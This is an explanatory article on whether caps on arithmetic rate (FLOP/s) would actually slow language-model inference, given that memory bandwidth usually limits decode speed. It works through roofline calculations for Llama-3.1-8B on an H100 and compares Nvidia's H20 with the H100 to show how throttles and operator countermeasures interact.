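# Memory bandwidth and arithmetic throughput as limits on language-model inference speed

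## What an inference speed limit would restrict

Inference means running a trained AI model, as when a language model produces text in reply to a question or a task. The speed at which it produces text depends on the model, the software that runs it and two properties of the chip. The chip's arithmetic rate is the number of floating-point operations (in effect, additions and multiplications of decimal numbers) it can perform each second, written FLOP/s. Its memory bandwidth is the number of bytes it can read from and write to its main memory each second.

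Some proposals for governing AI would cap inference speed, either by law or through a throttle, a mechanism in hardware or firmware that keeps a chip below its maximum speed. They commonly state the cap in FLOP/s. Such a cap slows a model only when arithmetic throughput limits its speed. Much of the time that a language model is generating text, memory bandwidth is the limit, and a chip can then lose a large part of its arithmetic throughput and still produce text about as fast as before. Anyone drafting a cap therefore needs to know which speed it should restrict and which part of the chip determines that speed.

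### Proposals that count operations

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues for hard limits on the computation used to train and operate AI, partly to keep systems from "operating too quickly". For operation, he would limit the inference compute rate, which the essay's *Appendixes* define as the computation used to produce each output in a series, divided by the time since the previous output. The eighth chapter, *How to not build AGI*, proposes an initial cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, adjustable later, and reporting from 10¹⁸ FLOP/s upward. A note to the chapter equates 10¹⁸ FLOP/s very roughly with 1,000 Nvidia H100s, graphics processing units (GPUs) that data centers use for AI, so the cap corresponds to about 100,000 of them.

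Applying the definition exactly would mean tracing every operation that could have affected an output. For one network running at a steady rate, the appendixes instead use the total speed of the cluster that runs it. This approximation can be far too high. A regulator would most easily use the cluster's rated speed, which measures the operations it could perform, but the definition counts only operations it did perform. The definition also excludes any operation that could not have changed the output in question. If a cluster serves 10,000 unrelated conversations, each reply depends on roughly a ten-thousandth of the work, yet the approximation assigns the whole cluster's speed to every reply.

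Aguirre separately lists a "speed limit" on a model among the powers that a chip's security features could give to a "governor" (by default, the company that sells the chip). The governor would set a maximum inference speed for the model. The chapter does not specify a unit for this limit. It suggests enforcing the limit by restricting which other chips a chip may connect to, or by "more sophisticated means". Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has used the phrase in an unrelated sense, calling for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes this as a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use a powerful new model to build its successor.

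*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes tamper-proof FLOP caps to stop large training runs. A counter in the chip, or in a sealed module attached to it, adds up the operations and halts the work when the count reaches a preset total. The cap limits the total number of operations (FLOP) but not their rate (FLOP/s), so a chip could run at full speed until it reached the cap. The paper notes that a system's memory operations help determine whether arithmetic or memory limits it, but sets such measures aside as too complex and variable to serve as a clear trigger. Leaving them out matters little for a cap on total operations, because a given training run needs the same number of operations however long the arithmetic units stand idle. It matters more for a limit on inference speed, because memory is often the main constraint on that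 speed.

Existing hardware does not force that choice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the H100 already has performance counters for both memory accesses and FLOPs, although they were designed for debugging and firmware can access them. According to the survey, metering secure enough for governance still needs research and development. The survey also describes a licensing scheme that would cut a GPU to 1% of its computational performance when its license expires, which is a throttle in the sense used here. It cites an official precedent for Aguirre's number as well. A 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, required cloud providers to report clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second if their networking also exceeded 100 Gbit/s.

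Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that five would restrict bandwidth or latency, while two would restrict FLOP rate and numerical precision. In the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, for instance, "bandwidth" refers to the links between chips, not to memory bandwidth, and they would reduce it to prevent large training clusters. Legislators have begun to propose throttling before public debate has settled such details. James (2026), in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, reports a US bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the throttling or shutdown of models that cost $100 million or more to train.

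### How a language model produces text

A language model consists mainly of weights, billions or trillions of numbers that its developers adjust during training and then leave fixed. It works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. To produce the next token, the chip multiplies the text so far, converted into numbers, by the weights in one layer after another. The last layer yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software picks a token and adds it to the text, and the chip runs through the model again.

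Inference has two phases. In the first, prefill, the chip processes the user's whole prompt at once. Because all the tokens are known in advance, the chip can apply each weight it reads from memory to every token in the prompt. With a prompt of several thousand tokens, it uses each weight thousands of times, so arithmetic throughput normally limits the speed. Prefill ends with the first token of the reply.

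Decode produces the remaining tokens, usually one per pass. The chip cannot start on a token until it has the previous one, which is part of the input. So for each token it reads the weights again and performs about one multiplication and one addition with each weight. (Some models use only part of their weights for each token; a model that uses all of them is called dense.) *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the weights loaded for a single token are used only once before the next step, and the arithmetic units sit idle in the meantime. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) puts the utilization of these units during decode on a data-center GPU below 10%.

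*The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* lists Nvidia's RTX Spark, a platform for laptops and compact desktops announced in June 2026, with 128 GB of memory and a bandwidth of roughly 300 GB/s. Reading a dense model that filled the memory would take more than 0.4 seconds, so the machine could generate at most two or three tokens per second for one user, even with a faster arithmetic unit.

Besides the weights, the chip has to read data about the earlier tokens. A language model relates each new token to the earlier ones through an operation called attention, which needs two sets of numbers for every earlier token in every layer: a key, which determines how relevant the token is, and a value, which carries its content. To avoid recomputing them at each step, the chip stores them in a KV cache, which grows with the text, and reads them back for every new token. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*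 (2026), which measured models of 7 to 8 billion weights serving one user at a time, treats the time needed to read the weights and the active KV cache as the minimum time per token. There are exceptions, such as on the L4, a small GPU, where the arithmetic of attention was no longer negligible once the context reached about 8,000 tokens.

Operators use much of the idle arithmetic capacity by batching, which means advancing many sequences in one pass. The chip reads the weights once and applies them to every sequence in the batch, so a single read can serve 32 users instead of one. Each sequence has its own KV cache, so batching does not save reads there. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* therefore describes attention during decode as limited by bandwidth at any batch size, and the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and share their weights across the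 batch, as limited by arithmetic when the batch is large.

### The path from memory to the arithmetic units

In most AI chips, the weights and the KV cache sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. To reach the arithmetic units, they first pass through the L2 cache, a small, fast memory on the processor that all of the GPU's cores share. An on-chip network then carries them to the individual cores. Each core has a still smaller memory, called shared memory because the threads running on that core share it. The arithmetic units take their operands from inside the core.

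Each level of memory on the way from HBM to the cores is faster and smaller than the one before it. An L2 cache holds tens of megabytes, and a large model's weights occupy tens or hundreds of gigabytes, so the weights cannot stay in the cache from one token to the next. The cache is still useful in prefill, because many cores need the same block of data at about the same time and can fetch it from L2 instead of HBM. In decode, most of the weights pass through the cache once per token before other weights replace them.

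A throttle could act at any point on this path. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) simulated throttling the main memory, L2 cache, on-chip network and shared memory, and found that prefill and decode respond differently. They did not throttle the arithmetic units because they judged that changing the compute pipeline would cost more and do more harm to other workloads.

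### Three speeds that a limit could target

"Inference speed" can mean any of three measurements, and the case for a limit is different for each.

Per-stream speed is the number of tokens per second a system produces for one sequence. It determines how fast a single AI agent can write, plan and act, and so how much time a person watching that agent has to intervene. Concerns about systems acting too fast for human supervision are mostly about per-stream speed.

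Chip throughput is the number of tokens per second that a chip produces for all its sequences together. Summed over a cluster, it affects how many copies of an agent an operator can run and how much total work they do. Ma and colleagues are considering total output when they treat an AI's capability as proportional to the quality of its output and to the tokens it produces per unit of time. On their account, an operator under a throttle must accept slower output or switch to a weaker model. The essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* likewise recommends measures such as FLOP/s over clock speed, and compares the operations of all AI systems in the world with those of all human brains, which it puts at 8×10²⁴ FLOP/s. Total FLOP/s is a reasonable measure of the aggregate, but it doesn't show how long any one answer takes.

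The time to first token is the pause between a prompt's arrival and the start of the reply. It consists of any wait in a queue plus the prefill. For an agent that reads long documents or large code files, it can make up much of a task's total time.

Suppose a chip performs 800 trillion FLOP/s and reads 4 trillion bytes per second. Its ridge point, the ratio of these two rates, is 200 operations per byte, close to the 206 that *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) gives for Nvidia's H200. The chip runs a dense model with 40 billion weights of one byte each. Reading the weights takes 10 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token, 80 billion operations, takes 0.1 milliseconds and overlaps with the reading. The arithmetic for a 10,000-token prompt, 800 trillion operations, takes one second. The table leaves out the KV cache, the arithmetic of attention and software inefficiency.

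| Chip | Time to first token | Per-stream speed | Chip throughput with 32 sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 1 second | 100 tokens/s | 3,200 tokens/s |
| Arithmetic rate halved | 2 seconds | 100 tokens/s | 3,200 tokens/s |
| Memory bandwidth halved | 1 second | 50 tokens/s | 1,600 tokens/s |

Halving the arithmetic rate doubles the wait for the first token but doesn't change how fast the model generates the rest. With a few hundred sequences in the batch, it would also reduce throughput. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* reports that on a real H200, slowing the processor's clock slows matrix multiplications in prefill, but in decode memory limits them at any clock speed. These operations take most of the GPU's time in both phases. Nvidia has built a commercial chip along these lines, the H20, which has far less arithmetic throughput than the H100 but ample memory bandwidth.

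A limit on total throughput would leave a different gap, because an operator could comply by serving fewer sequences at the same speed. If a rule held the unrestricted chip to 1,600 tokens per second, the operator could serve 16 sequences instead of 32, each still at 100 tokens per second.

Aguirre's cap has this property on a much larger scale. For the model in the example, 10²⁰ FLOP/s is enough arithmetic for 1.25 billion tokens per second, or 12.5 million streams at 100 tokens per second each, and the cap would slow none of them. In the chapter, the cap is meant to limit how much inference a whole system of connected networks can perform, and an aggregate limit is sensible for that purpose. But it does little to limit the speed of a single agent. A rule to do that would have to limit per-stream speed directly or restrict the part of the chip that determines it.

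## Calculating whether memory or arithmetic is the limit

The arithmetic time for one pass through a model is the number of operations divided by the chip's FLOP/s, and the memory time is the number of bytes the chip moves during that pass divided by its memory bandwidth. Whichever time is longer limits the model's speed. Throttling the other resource has little or no effect until that resource becomes the slower one. The inputs come from the chip's specification sheet and a description of the model, so a regulator can run the calculation on a proposed cap before anyone implements it.

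### The roofline bound

A chip can fetch the data for its next calculation while it performs the current one. As *How fast can an LLM go?*, a blog post on the theoretical limits of inference, explains, only the longer of the two activities then matters. If the overlap is perfect, the pass takes exactly that long. If it is imperfect, the pass takes longer. This gives a minimum:

pass time ≥ the larger of (operations ÷ FLOP/s) and (bytes ÷ memory bandwidth)

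Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008) stated the same bound as a rate in *Roofline*. They wanted to give programmers a simple way to see what limited a program's speed on the multicore processors of the time. A program's arithmetic intensity is the number of operations it performs per byte it moves to or from memory. The rate at which it performs operations cannot exceed either the chip's peak FLOP/s or memory bandwidth multiplied by arithmetic intensity. On a graph of attainable speed against intensity, the bound slopes upward and then runs flat, like a roof.

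The slope meets the flat part at the ridge point, which equals the chip's FLOP/s divided by its memory bandwidth. This is the lowest arithmetic intensity at which a program can use the chip's full arithmetic rate. Memory limits programs with a lower intensity, and arithmetic limits those with a higher one. When calculating intensity, Williams and colleagues counted only the traffic that reaches main memory, not accesses served by the caches.

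An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and reads 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so its ridge point is 295 operations per byte. Data sheets often quote an arithmetic rate that assumes sparsity, a feature that speeds up multiplication when the weights contain zeros in a regular pattern. For ordinary models, the reader has to halve that rate. The rate also doubles when the chip works on 8-bit numbers, so a cap stated in FLOP/s has to specify both the number format and whether it assumes sparsity.

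*Roofline* compares two AMD processors with the same memory bandwidth, the Opteron X2 and the Opteron X4. The X4's peak arithmetic rate was slightly more than four times the X2's, which raised the ridge point from 1.0 to 4.4 operations per byte. Only programs that did more than 1 operation per byte could therefore run faster on the X4. Throttling the X4's arithmetic to the X2's rate would slow only those programs.

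The bound gives the best possible speed, and real systems fall short of it. For instance, *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* found that an H100 running an 8-billion-weight model for one user reached about 30% of that speed.

### Counting operations and bytes in a pass

*Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) applies this analysis to transformers, the networks behind most language models, and calls the two quantities "compute time" and "memory time". A dense model with N weights performs about 2N operations per token, so a decode pass over a batch of b sequences takes about 2Nb operations.

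A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes, so reading all N weights moves 2N bytes. The chip reads them once per pass, whatever the batch size. Dividing 2Nb operations by 2N bytes gives b operations per byte, so decode with 16-bit weights performs about one operation per byte for each sequence in the batch.

For a single user, that is one operation per byte on a chip with a ridge point of 295. Singh (2026) points out in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* that no software improvement can then raise the use of the arithmetic units above a fraction of one percent. Counting only the weights, an H100 would have to process about 295 sequences together before arithmetic became the limit. For Google's TPU v5e chip, the number is 240. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes this as difficult to achieve except in bulk processing, because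 it requires 240 simultaneous requests, each with its own KV cache.

In prefill, prompt length replaces b. A 2,048-token prompt yields about 2,000 operations per byte, well above the ridge point.

The KV cache adds to the bytes. For each token it occupies:

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The factor of 2 accounts for the cache holding both a key and a value. A head is one of several attention calculations that run in parallel in each layer, and the head dimension is the length of the list of numbers it works with. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. With two bytes per number, its cache takes 131,072 bytes per token, or 0.27 GB for a sequence of 2,048 tokens. Its weights take 16.06 GB.

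One sequence's cache is small beside the weights, but the total grows with the batch. Pope and colleagues give an extreme case: for a model of more than 500 billion weights with an older form of attention, 512 sequences of 2,048 tokens need 3 TB of cache, three times the size of the model. If K is the number of bytes in one sequence's cache, the bound for a decode pass with 16-bit weights becomes:

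pass time ≥ the larger of (2Nb ÷ FLOP/s) and ((2N + bK) ÷ memory bandwidth)

Attention also requires arithmetic. In Llama-3.1-8B, four heads share each stored key and value, so by Singh's formula, attention performs four operations per byte of cache. With 2,048 tokens in the cache, this comes to 1.1 billion operations per new token, compared with 16.06 billion for the weights. The figures below exclude attention arithmetic unless otherwise noted.

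### Llama-3.1-8B on an H100

For each token it generates for one user with a context of 2,048 tokens, the chip has to read 16.06 GB of weights and 0.27 GB of cache, which takes 4.87 milliseconds at 3.35 TB/s. The 16.06 billion operations take 0.016 milliseconds at 989 TFLOP/s. Reading memory takes 300 times as long as the arithmetic and limits the model to at most 205 tokens per second.

If a throttle reduces the arithmetic rate 6.7-fold, to 148 TFLOP/s, without changing the memory bandwidth, the arithmetic takes 0.11 milliseconds. This is still only about 1/45 of the memory time, so the limit remains 205 tokens per second. The table shows the same calculation for larger batches, with 2,048 tokens of context per sequence, and for the prefill of one 2,048-token prompt.

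| Workload | Memory time | Arithmetic time at 989 TFLOP/s | Arithmetic time at 148 TFLOP/s | Minimum pass time before the cut | Minimum pass time after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, 1 sequence | 4.87 ms | 0.02 ms | 0.11 ms | 4.87 ms | 4.87 ms |
| Decode, 32 sequences | 7.36 ms | 0.52 ms | 3.47 ms | 7.36 ms | 7.36 ms |
| Decode, 128 sequences | 15.05 ms | 2.08 ms | 13.89 ms | 15.05 ms | 15.05 ms |
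| Decode, 200 sequences | 20.82 ms | 3.25 ms | 21.70 ms | 20.82 ms | 21.70 ms |
| Prefill, 2,048 tokens | 4.87 ms | 33.3 ms | 222 ms | 33.3 ms | 222 ms |

By this calculation, the cut does not affect decode until the batch reaches about 169 sequences, where the two times are equal. At 200 sequences, decode is 4% slower. Including attention's arithmetic would raise the slowdown to 11% but still leave the batch of 128 unaffected. An H100's 80 GB of memory can hold the weights and at most 238 caches of this size, so the batch cannot grow much beyond the size in the last decode row.

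Prefill slows by the full factor of 6.7. How much a user notices depends on the relative lengths of the prompt and reply. For a 2,048-token prompt and a 500-token reply, the minimum total time rises from about 2.5 to 2.7 seconds, or 8%. If the reply is only 20 tokens long, as when an agent reads a document and picks its next action, the total rises from 0.13 to 0.32 seconds, which is 2.4 times as long.

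### How far the result depends on overlap

The decode figures assume that the chip overlaps all its memory reads with all its arithmetic throughout the pass. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* gives the larger of the memory and arithmetic times as the lower bound on the total time, and their sum as the upper bound. The true time depends on how much the two overlap. *Inference Economics of Language Models*, from Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, also relies on assumptions about which activities can overlap to estimate the speed of a pass.

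Memory transfers and arithmetic may not overlap perfectly during decode, because the feed-forward part of each layer needs the output of attention. At large batch sizes, the feed-forward part is heavy on arithmetic but attention is not. If the software runs them strictly in turn, the arithmetic units are mostly idle during attention because the feed-forward multiplications cannot start until it finishes.

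The step-time formula in *All About Transformer Inference* takes this view. It adds the time needed to read the KV cache to whichever is longer, reading the weights or multiplying by them:

pass time = (bK ÷ memory bandwidth) + the larger of (2N ÷ memory bandwidth) and (2Nb ÷ FLOP/s)

For the unthrottled H100, this formula gives the same decode times as the table, because up to 295 sequences the chip takes longer to read the weights than to multiply by them. After the cut, multiplying takes longer starting at 44 sequences. A pass with 128 sequences then takes 24.1 milliseconds instead of 15.05, or 60% longer. A pass with 200 sequences takes 37.7 milliseconds, 81% longer than before the cut.

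Under both formulas, the cut has no effect on batches of up to 44 sequences. Between 44 and 169, it may have no effect or may slow decode considerably, depending on how well the software overlaps the work. Beyond 169, decode slows under both. It is much safer to claim that an arithmetic cap hardly slows a single stream than to claim the same of a busy server. Even with no overlap at all, including inside the individual multiplications, one sequence would slow by only 2%.

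An arithmetic cap might therefore noticeably reduce a chip's throughput without lowering the maximum speed per stream, which an operator could still reach by keeping the batch small.

### Why longer contexts favor the memory limit

With the cache included, the arithmetic intensity of decode is 2Nb ÷ (2N + bK). For Llama-3.1-8B at 2,048 tokens, that is 21 operations per byte with 32 sequences, 41 with 128 and 46 with 200. As the batch grows, the intensity approaches 2N ÷ K, which is 60, or 64 if attention's arithmetic is counted. Both values are far below 295, so if the overlap is good, no batch size makes arithmetic the overall limit on an unthrottled H100 at this context length.

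*WaveFront Decoding* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for models that send each token through the same block of layers several times. When sequences do not share a cache, the arithmetic intensity approaches a ceiling as the batch grows, and this ceiling is lower for longer contexts. In the cases the paper analyzes, the ceilings are 5 to 22 times lower than the ridge points of the two GPUs. They would reach the ridge points only with contexts shorter than about 200 tokens.

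For Llama-3.1-8B on an H100, the corresponding context length is about 415 tokens. With shorter contexts, a large enough batch can make arithmetic the limit even without a throttle. In the table, arithmetic eventually becomes the throttled chip's limit because its ridge point of 44 is below the ceiling of 60. Doubling the context to 4,096 tokens halves the ceiling to 30. With perfect overlap, memory would then be the limit on the throttled chip at any batch size, as it would for any context longer than about 2,800 tokens.

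Poor overlap also matters less at long contexts. At 8,192 tokens, each sequence needs 1.07 GB of cache, and the H100's memory can hold the caches of at most 59 sequences beside the weights. If the chip reads the cache and multiplies without any overlap, the cut in arithmetic throughput lengthens a pass with 59 sequences by only 7%, because most of the time is spent reading the cache, which the cut does not slow.

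Long contexts by themselves also slow the model down. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* lists the cache of an 8-billion-weight Llama model at 17.2 GB for a context of 128K tokens, slightly more than the 16 GB of weights. On the same chip, a single stream can reach 205 tokens per second with a context of 2,048 tokens but only about 101 with 128K.

Singh uses "crossover" to mean the context length at which the chip starts reading more cache than weights. For Llama-3.1-8B, it is about 122,500 tokens with one sequence and about 2,048 with 60 running together. *HiKV* (2026) estimated that, at long context, the cache made up around 20% of memory traffic for an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model with one sequence and over 90% with 64. By the formula above, those shares correspond to a context of roughly 30,000 tokens.

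The crossover helps predict how an operator will respond to a bandwidth limit, because shrinking the weights saves the most time before it and shrinking the cache saves the most time after it.

### What quantization does to the bytes

Quantization stores a model's numbers in fewer bits. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* reports that GPTQ, a widely used method, compresses weights to three or four bits with minimal loss of accuracy. In the simplest setup, the chip reads the compressed weights from memory, converts them back to 16 bits inside its cores and multiplies as before. The number of operations stays the same, but the bytes of weights fall by half at 8 bits and by three quarters at 4 bits. The glossary entry *Memory bound vs compute bound*, from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, attributes quantized models' faster decode to this reduction.

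The next table gives the maximum per-stream speed of Llama-3.1-8B on an unthrottled H100, in tokens per second. It assumes perfect overlap, a context of 2,048 tokens and a KV cache that stays at 16 bits.

| Bits per weight | Size of weights | 1 sequence | 32 sequences | 128 sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16.06 GB | 205 | 136 | 66 |
| 8 | 8.03 GB | 404 | 202 | 79 |
| 4 | 4.02 GB | 782 | 266 | 87 |

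Reducing the weights from 16 to 4 bits makes decode 3.8 times as fast for one sequence. It makes decode only 31% faster for 128 sequences, because most of the bytes read are then from the key-value cache.

Pope and colleagues observed the effect on PaLM, Google's 540-billion-weight model. With a batch of 64 sequences, a decode step took 36.9 milliseconds with 16-bit weights and 28.5 with 8-bit weights. Their 64-chip system could read memory at a combined 76.8 TB/s. If both runs used all 64 chips, the 8-bit weights should have saved 7 milliseconds by reducing the data read by 540 GB, which is fairly close to the measured saving of 8.4. At large batch sizes, the chip time per token was about the same in both formats, because the chips still did the arithmetic in 16 bits and arithmetic took most of the time.

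Smaller weights speed up inference only if the software can exploit them. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* timed a 7-billion-weight model on an L4 GPU at 62.3 milliseconds per token with 16-bit weights. Three ways of running it with 4-bit weights took 59.4, 45.2 and 17.4 milliseconds. Only the last came close to the fourfold speedup expected from reading a quarter as many bytes.

Quantizing the weights also lowers the number of sequences at which arithmetic becomes the limit, so an operator who quantizes to get around a bandwidth limit is more likely to reach the arithmetic limit, at least on a busy server. How To Scale Your Model calculates that the TPU v5e's threshold falls from 240 sequences to 120 with 8-bit weights and 16-bit arithmetic. It returns to 240 if the chip also does the arithmetic in 8 bits, which it can do at twice the rate. For Llama-3.1-8B on the throttled H100,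 4-bit weights with 16-bit arithmetic would lower the threshold from 169 sequences to about 42, assuming perfect overlap.

Operators can also compress the KV cache by quantizing it or by discarding the entries for tokens that seem unlikely to matter later. Singh cites a method that keeps about a quarter of the entries and nearly matches the full cache's overall benchmark scores. But the model cannot recover discarded entries, and accuracy can collapse on tasks where the answer might depend on any part of the text. For 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens, reading a quarter of the cache would cut the minimum pass time from 15.05 to 7.36 milliseconds.

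### Bytes per second and tokens per second

When memory is the limit, the maximum per-stream speed equals the memory bandwidth divided by the bytes the chip reads in each decode pass. Even when a cap fixes the bandwidth, the operator can considerably change the number of bytes read.

Suppose a regulator wants to limit Llama-3.1-8B to 50 tokens per second for a single user with 2,048 tokens of context. With 16-bit weights, generating each token requires reading 16.33 GB from memory, so the regulator caps memory bandwidth at 816 GB/s, about a quarter of the H100's bandwidth. If the operator then switches to 4-bit weights, each token requires reading only 4.28 GB, and the model can generate 191 tokens per second under the same cap, almost as fast as the 16-bit version on an unrestricted H100.

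The regulator could assume 4-bit weights from the start and set the cap at 214 GB/s. That would limit the quantized model to 50 tokens per second, but anyone who needed the 16-bit version would get only 13. An operator could also switch to a smaller model, or split the weights across several chips so that each chip reads only part of them. Speculative decoding can also reduce the bytes read per token by producing several tokens in one pass, and latent attention does so by storing a more compact cache.

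A bandwidth cap also does not determine total output. At 816 GB/s, the 16-bit model produces 50 tokens per second for one user. With 32 users, it produces about 33 for each, or 1,060 in total. Converting a bandwidth figure into tokens per second therefore requires a stated workload: the model, the number of bits per weight, the length and format of the KV cache, and the batch size. Whoever sets the cap has to choose that workload with the operator's likely countermeasures in mind.

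Adding an arithmetic cap would block some of these countermeasures for large batches. With 4-bit weights and a quarter of the cache, a pass with 128 sequences needs at least 3.76 milliseconds on an unthrottled H100. With arithmetic capped at 148 TFLOP/s, it needs at least 13.9 milliseconds, so the operator loses nearly all of the gain from compression. For a single stream, the arithmetic takes only 0.11 milliseconds at the capped rate, so the cap would not reduce the speedup.

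## The H20 compared with the H100

Nvidia designed the H20 for sale in China after the United States tightened its export rules in October 2023, and set its arithmetic rate low enough to comply. The chip belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H100 and runs the same software. It has 15% of the H100's arithmetic rate but 19% more memory bandwidth. Chinese companies have served large language models on the H20 and published their measurements, so comparing the two chips is close to a field test of how limiting a chip's arithmetic rate affects inference.

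### Specifications and ridge points

Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the payment service Alipay, runs H20s on a very large scale. *Together with SGLang*, a paper by its engineers (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), lists the H20's specifications beside those of the H800, an earlier Nvidia chip for China. The H800 has the H100's arithmetic rate and memory bandwidth but slower links to other GPUs. Most published comparisons use the H800 because Chinese firms own it. Some of the tests below use another version of the H20, which has 141 GB of faster memory.

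| | H20 | H20 (141 GB) | H100 | H800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic (TFLOP/s) | 148 | 148 | 989 | 989 |
| 8-bit arithmetic (TFLOP/s) | 296 | 296 | 1,979 | 1,979 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 4.0 | 4.8 | 3.35 | 3.35 |
| Memory capacity (GB) | 96 | 141 | 80 | 80 |
| NVLink bandwidth (GB/s) | 900 | 900 | 900 | 400 |
| Ridge point, 16-bit (operations per byte) | 37 | 31 | 295 | 295 |
| Ridge point, 8-bit (operations per byte) | 74 | 62 | 590 | 590 |

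NVLink, Nvidia's connection between the GPUs in a server, runs at 900 GB/s on the H20, according to Zhang and colleagues. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), who tested H20s at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, give the same figure in *RollArt*. Nvidia reduced NVLink's speed on the H800 but not on the H20. The network between servers depends on the buyer. Ant's H20 servers have four 400 Gbit/s network cards each, and its H800 servers have eight.

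### What the specifications predict

A workload that performs fewer than 37 operations per byte in 16-bit arithmetic should run 19% faster on the H20, because memory bandwidth limits both chips. Above 295 operations per byte, arithmetic throughput limits both, and the H100 should be 6.7 times as fast. The H100 overtakes the H20 at 44 operations per byte, where the H100's memory bandwidth can sustain 148 TFLOP/s, the H20's peak throughput.

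The throttled H100 in the earlier Llama-3.1-8B example had the H20's arithmetic rate, so its prefill time also applies to the H20. In decode, the H20's extra bandwidth raises the maximum for a single user from 205 to 245 tokens per second. The H20 should lose this lead when the batch reaches 169 sequences if memory reads and arithmetic overlap perfectly, or about 50 if the software alternates between reading the cache and multiplying.

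In *Think Before You Grid-Search*, Liu (2026) makes similar predictions for a much larger model patterned on DeepSeek-V3.2. This mixture-of-experts model divides most of its weights into blocks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them, so it uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights per token. If 16 chips reach half their peak arithmetic rate, processing an 8,192-token prompt takes at least 256 milliseconds on H20s and about 38 on H100s.

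Decode looks much better for the H20. With 64 requests in progress, the tokens together use about 87% of the experts in each layer, so the chips read most of the weights but use each one for only a few tokens. Liu calculates 3.0 milliseconds of arithmetic per pass and 15.3 or 19.7 milliseconds of memory reads, depending on how the chips divide the model. These calculations use data-sheet figures, but Liu also tested H20s on a working cluster, where they reached 81% of their rated memory bandwidth and 89% of their rated 8-bit arithmetic throughput.

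### The claim that the H20 is 20% faster

The best-known comparison predates the H20's mass production. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, SemiAnalysis, November 9, 2023) described one of Nvidia's new chips for China as "over 20% faster than the H100 in LLM inference", and the headline identifies that chip as the H20. The article's public introduction mentions product samples but no benchmark, and does not state whether the figure was measured or calculated. Calculation seems more likely, given the article's date and the figure's closeness to the 19% difference in memory bandwidth.

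Later writers have repeated the claim as a fact about the chip. Somala writes in *Ban the H20* that the H20 produces 20% more tokens per second than the H100 at its peak and takes 25% less time between tokens at low batch sizes. The first figure is plausible for decode, but the second is harder to explain because the H20's extra bandwidth can shorten a memory-limited pass by only 16%.

Architects' Tech Alliance's *Performance Analysis of NVIDIA H20 and L20 AI Inference Chips* also reports a test of Llama-2-13B, an older model from Meta, in which the H20 ran at 1.1 times the H100's speed. The test used 16-bit arithmetic and 16 sequences, and the result is an average over three combinations of prompt and reply length. Prefill was reportedly slower on the H20 and decode faster, as the specifications predict. But the article names neither the software nor the lengths, and it is an online repost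 whose original has not been found, so it adds little to the calculation.

### Attention measured by itself

Meng and Pan (2026) provide a much more controlled comparison in *GQLA*. They timed attention alone on one H800 and one 141 GB H20, using 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens and 16-bit arithmetic.

Meng and Pan tested two forms of attention. Grouped-query attention, in which groups of heads share keys and values as in Llama-3.1-8B, performs 16 operations per byte of cache in their tests. Latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced, compresses the keys and values of all heads into one short list of numbers per token. The chip then reads less data but does more arithmetic on each byte, about 242 operations. They timed each form with all 128 heads on one chip, and again with the 16 heads that each chip would handle if eight chips shared the work. The table compares their measurements with the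 roofline bound for the two chips.

| Form of attention | Operations per byte | Predicted H20 speed relative to H800 | Measured H20 speed relative to H800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query, all heads | 16 | 1.43 | 1.35 |
| Grouped-query, one eighth of the heads | 16 | 1.43 | 1.33 |
| Latent, all heads | 242 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Latent, one eighth of the heads | 30 | 1.43 | 0.31 |

The prediction is close in the first three cases. It is almost exact for latent attention with all heads on one chip, where the H800 processed 261,300 tokens per second during decode and the H20 processed 47,400. The H20 was therefore 5.5 times slower, even though decode is the phase in which it should do well.

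In the last case the prediction fails badly. At 30 operations per byte, the workload is just below the H20's ridge point, yet the H20 reached less than a third of the H800's speed. The likely cause is wasted arithmetic. As Zhang and colleagues explain, the matrix instruction on Hopper chips always processes 64 rows at a time. Sixteen heads fill only a quarter of those rows, so the chip wastes the arithmetic on the rest. With an eighth of the heads, the H20 should have processed about eight times as many tokens. It processed only twice as many, as expected if three quarters of the arithmetic was wasted. The H20, unlike the H800, lacks the arithmetic throughput to absorb this waste.

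Programmers can recover some of the loss. *FlashMLA-ETAP* (2025) rearranges latent attention on the H20 so that the long dimension, the length of the text so far, fills the rows. With 16 sequences of 64K tokens, it ran 2.78 times as fast as FlashMLA, the program it improves on.

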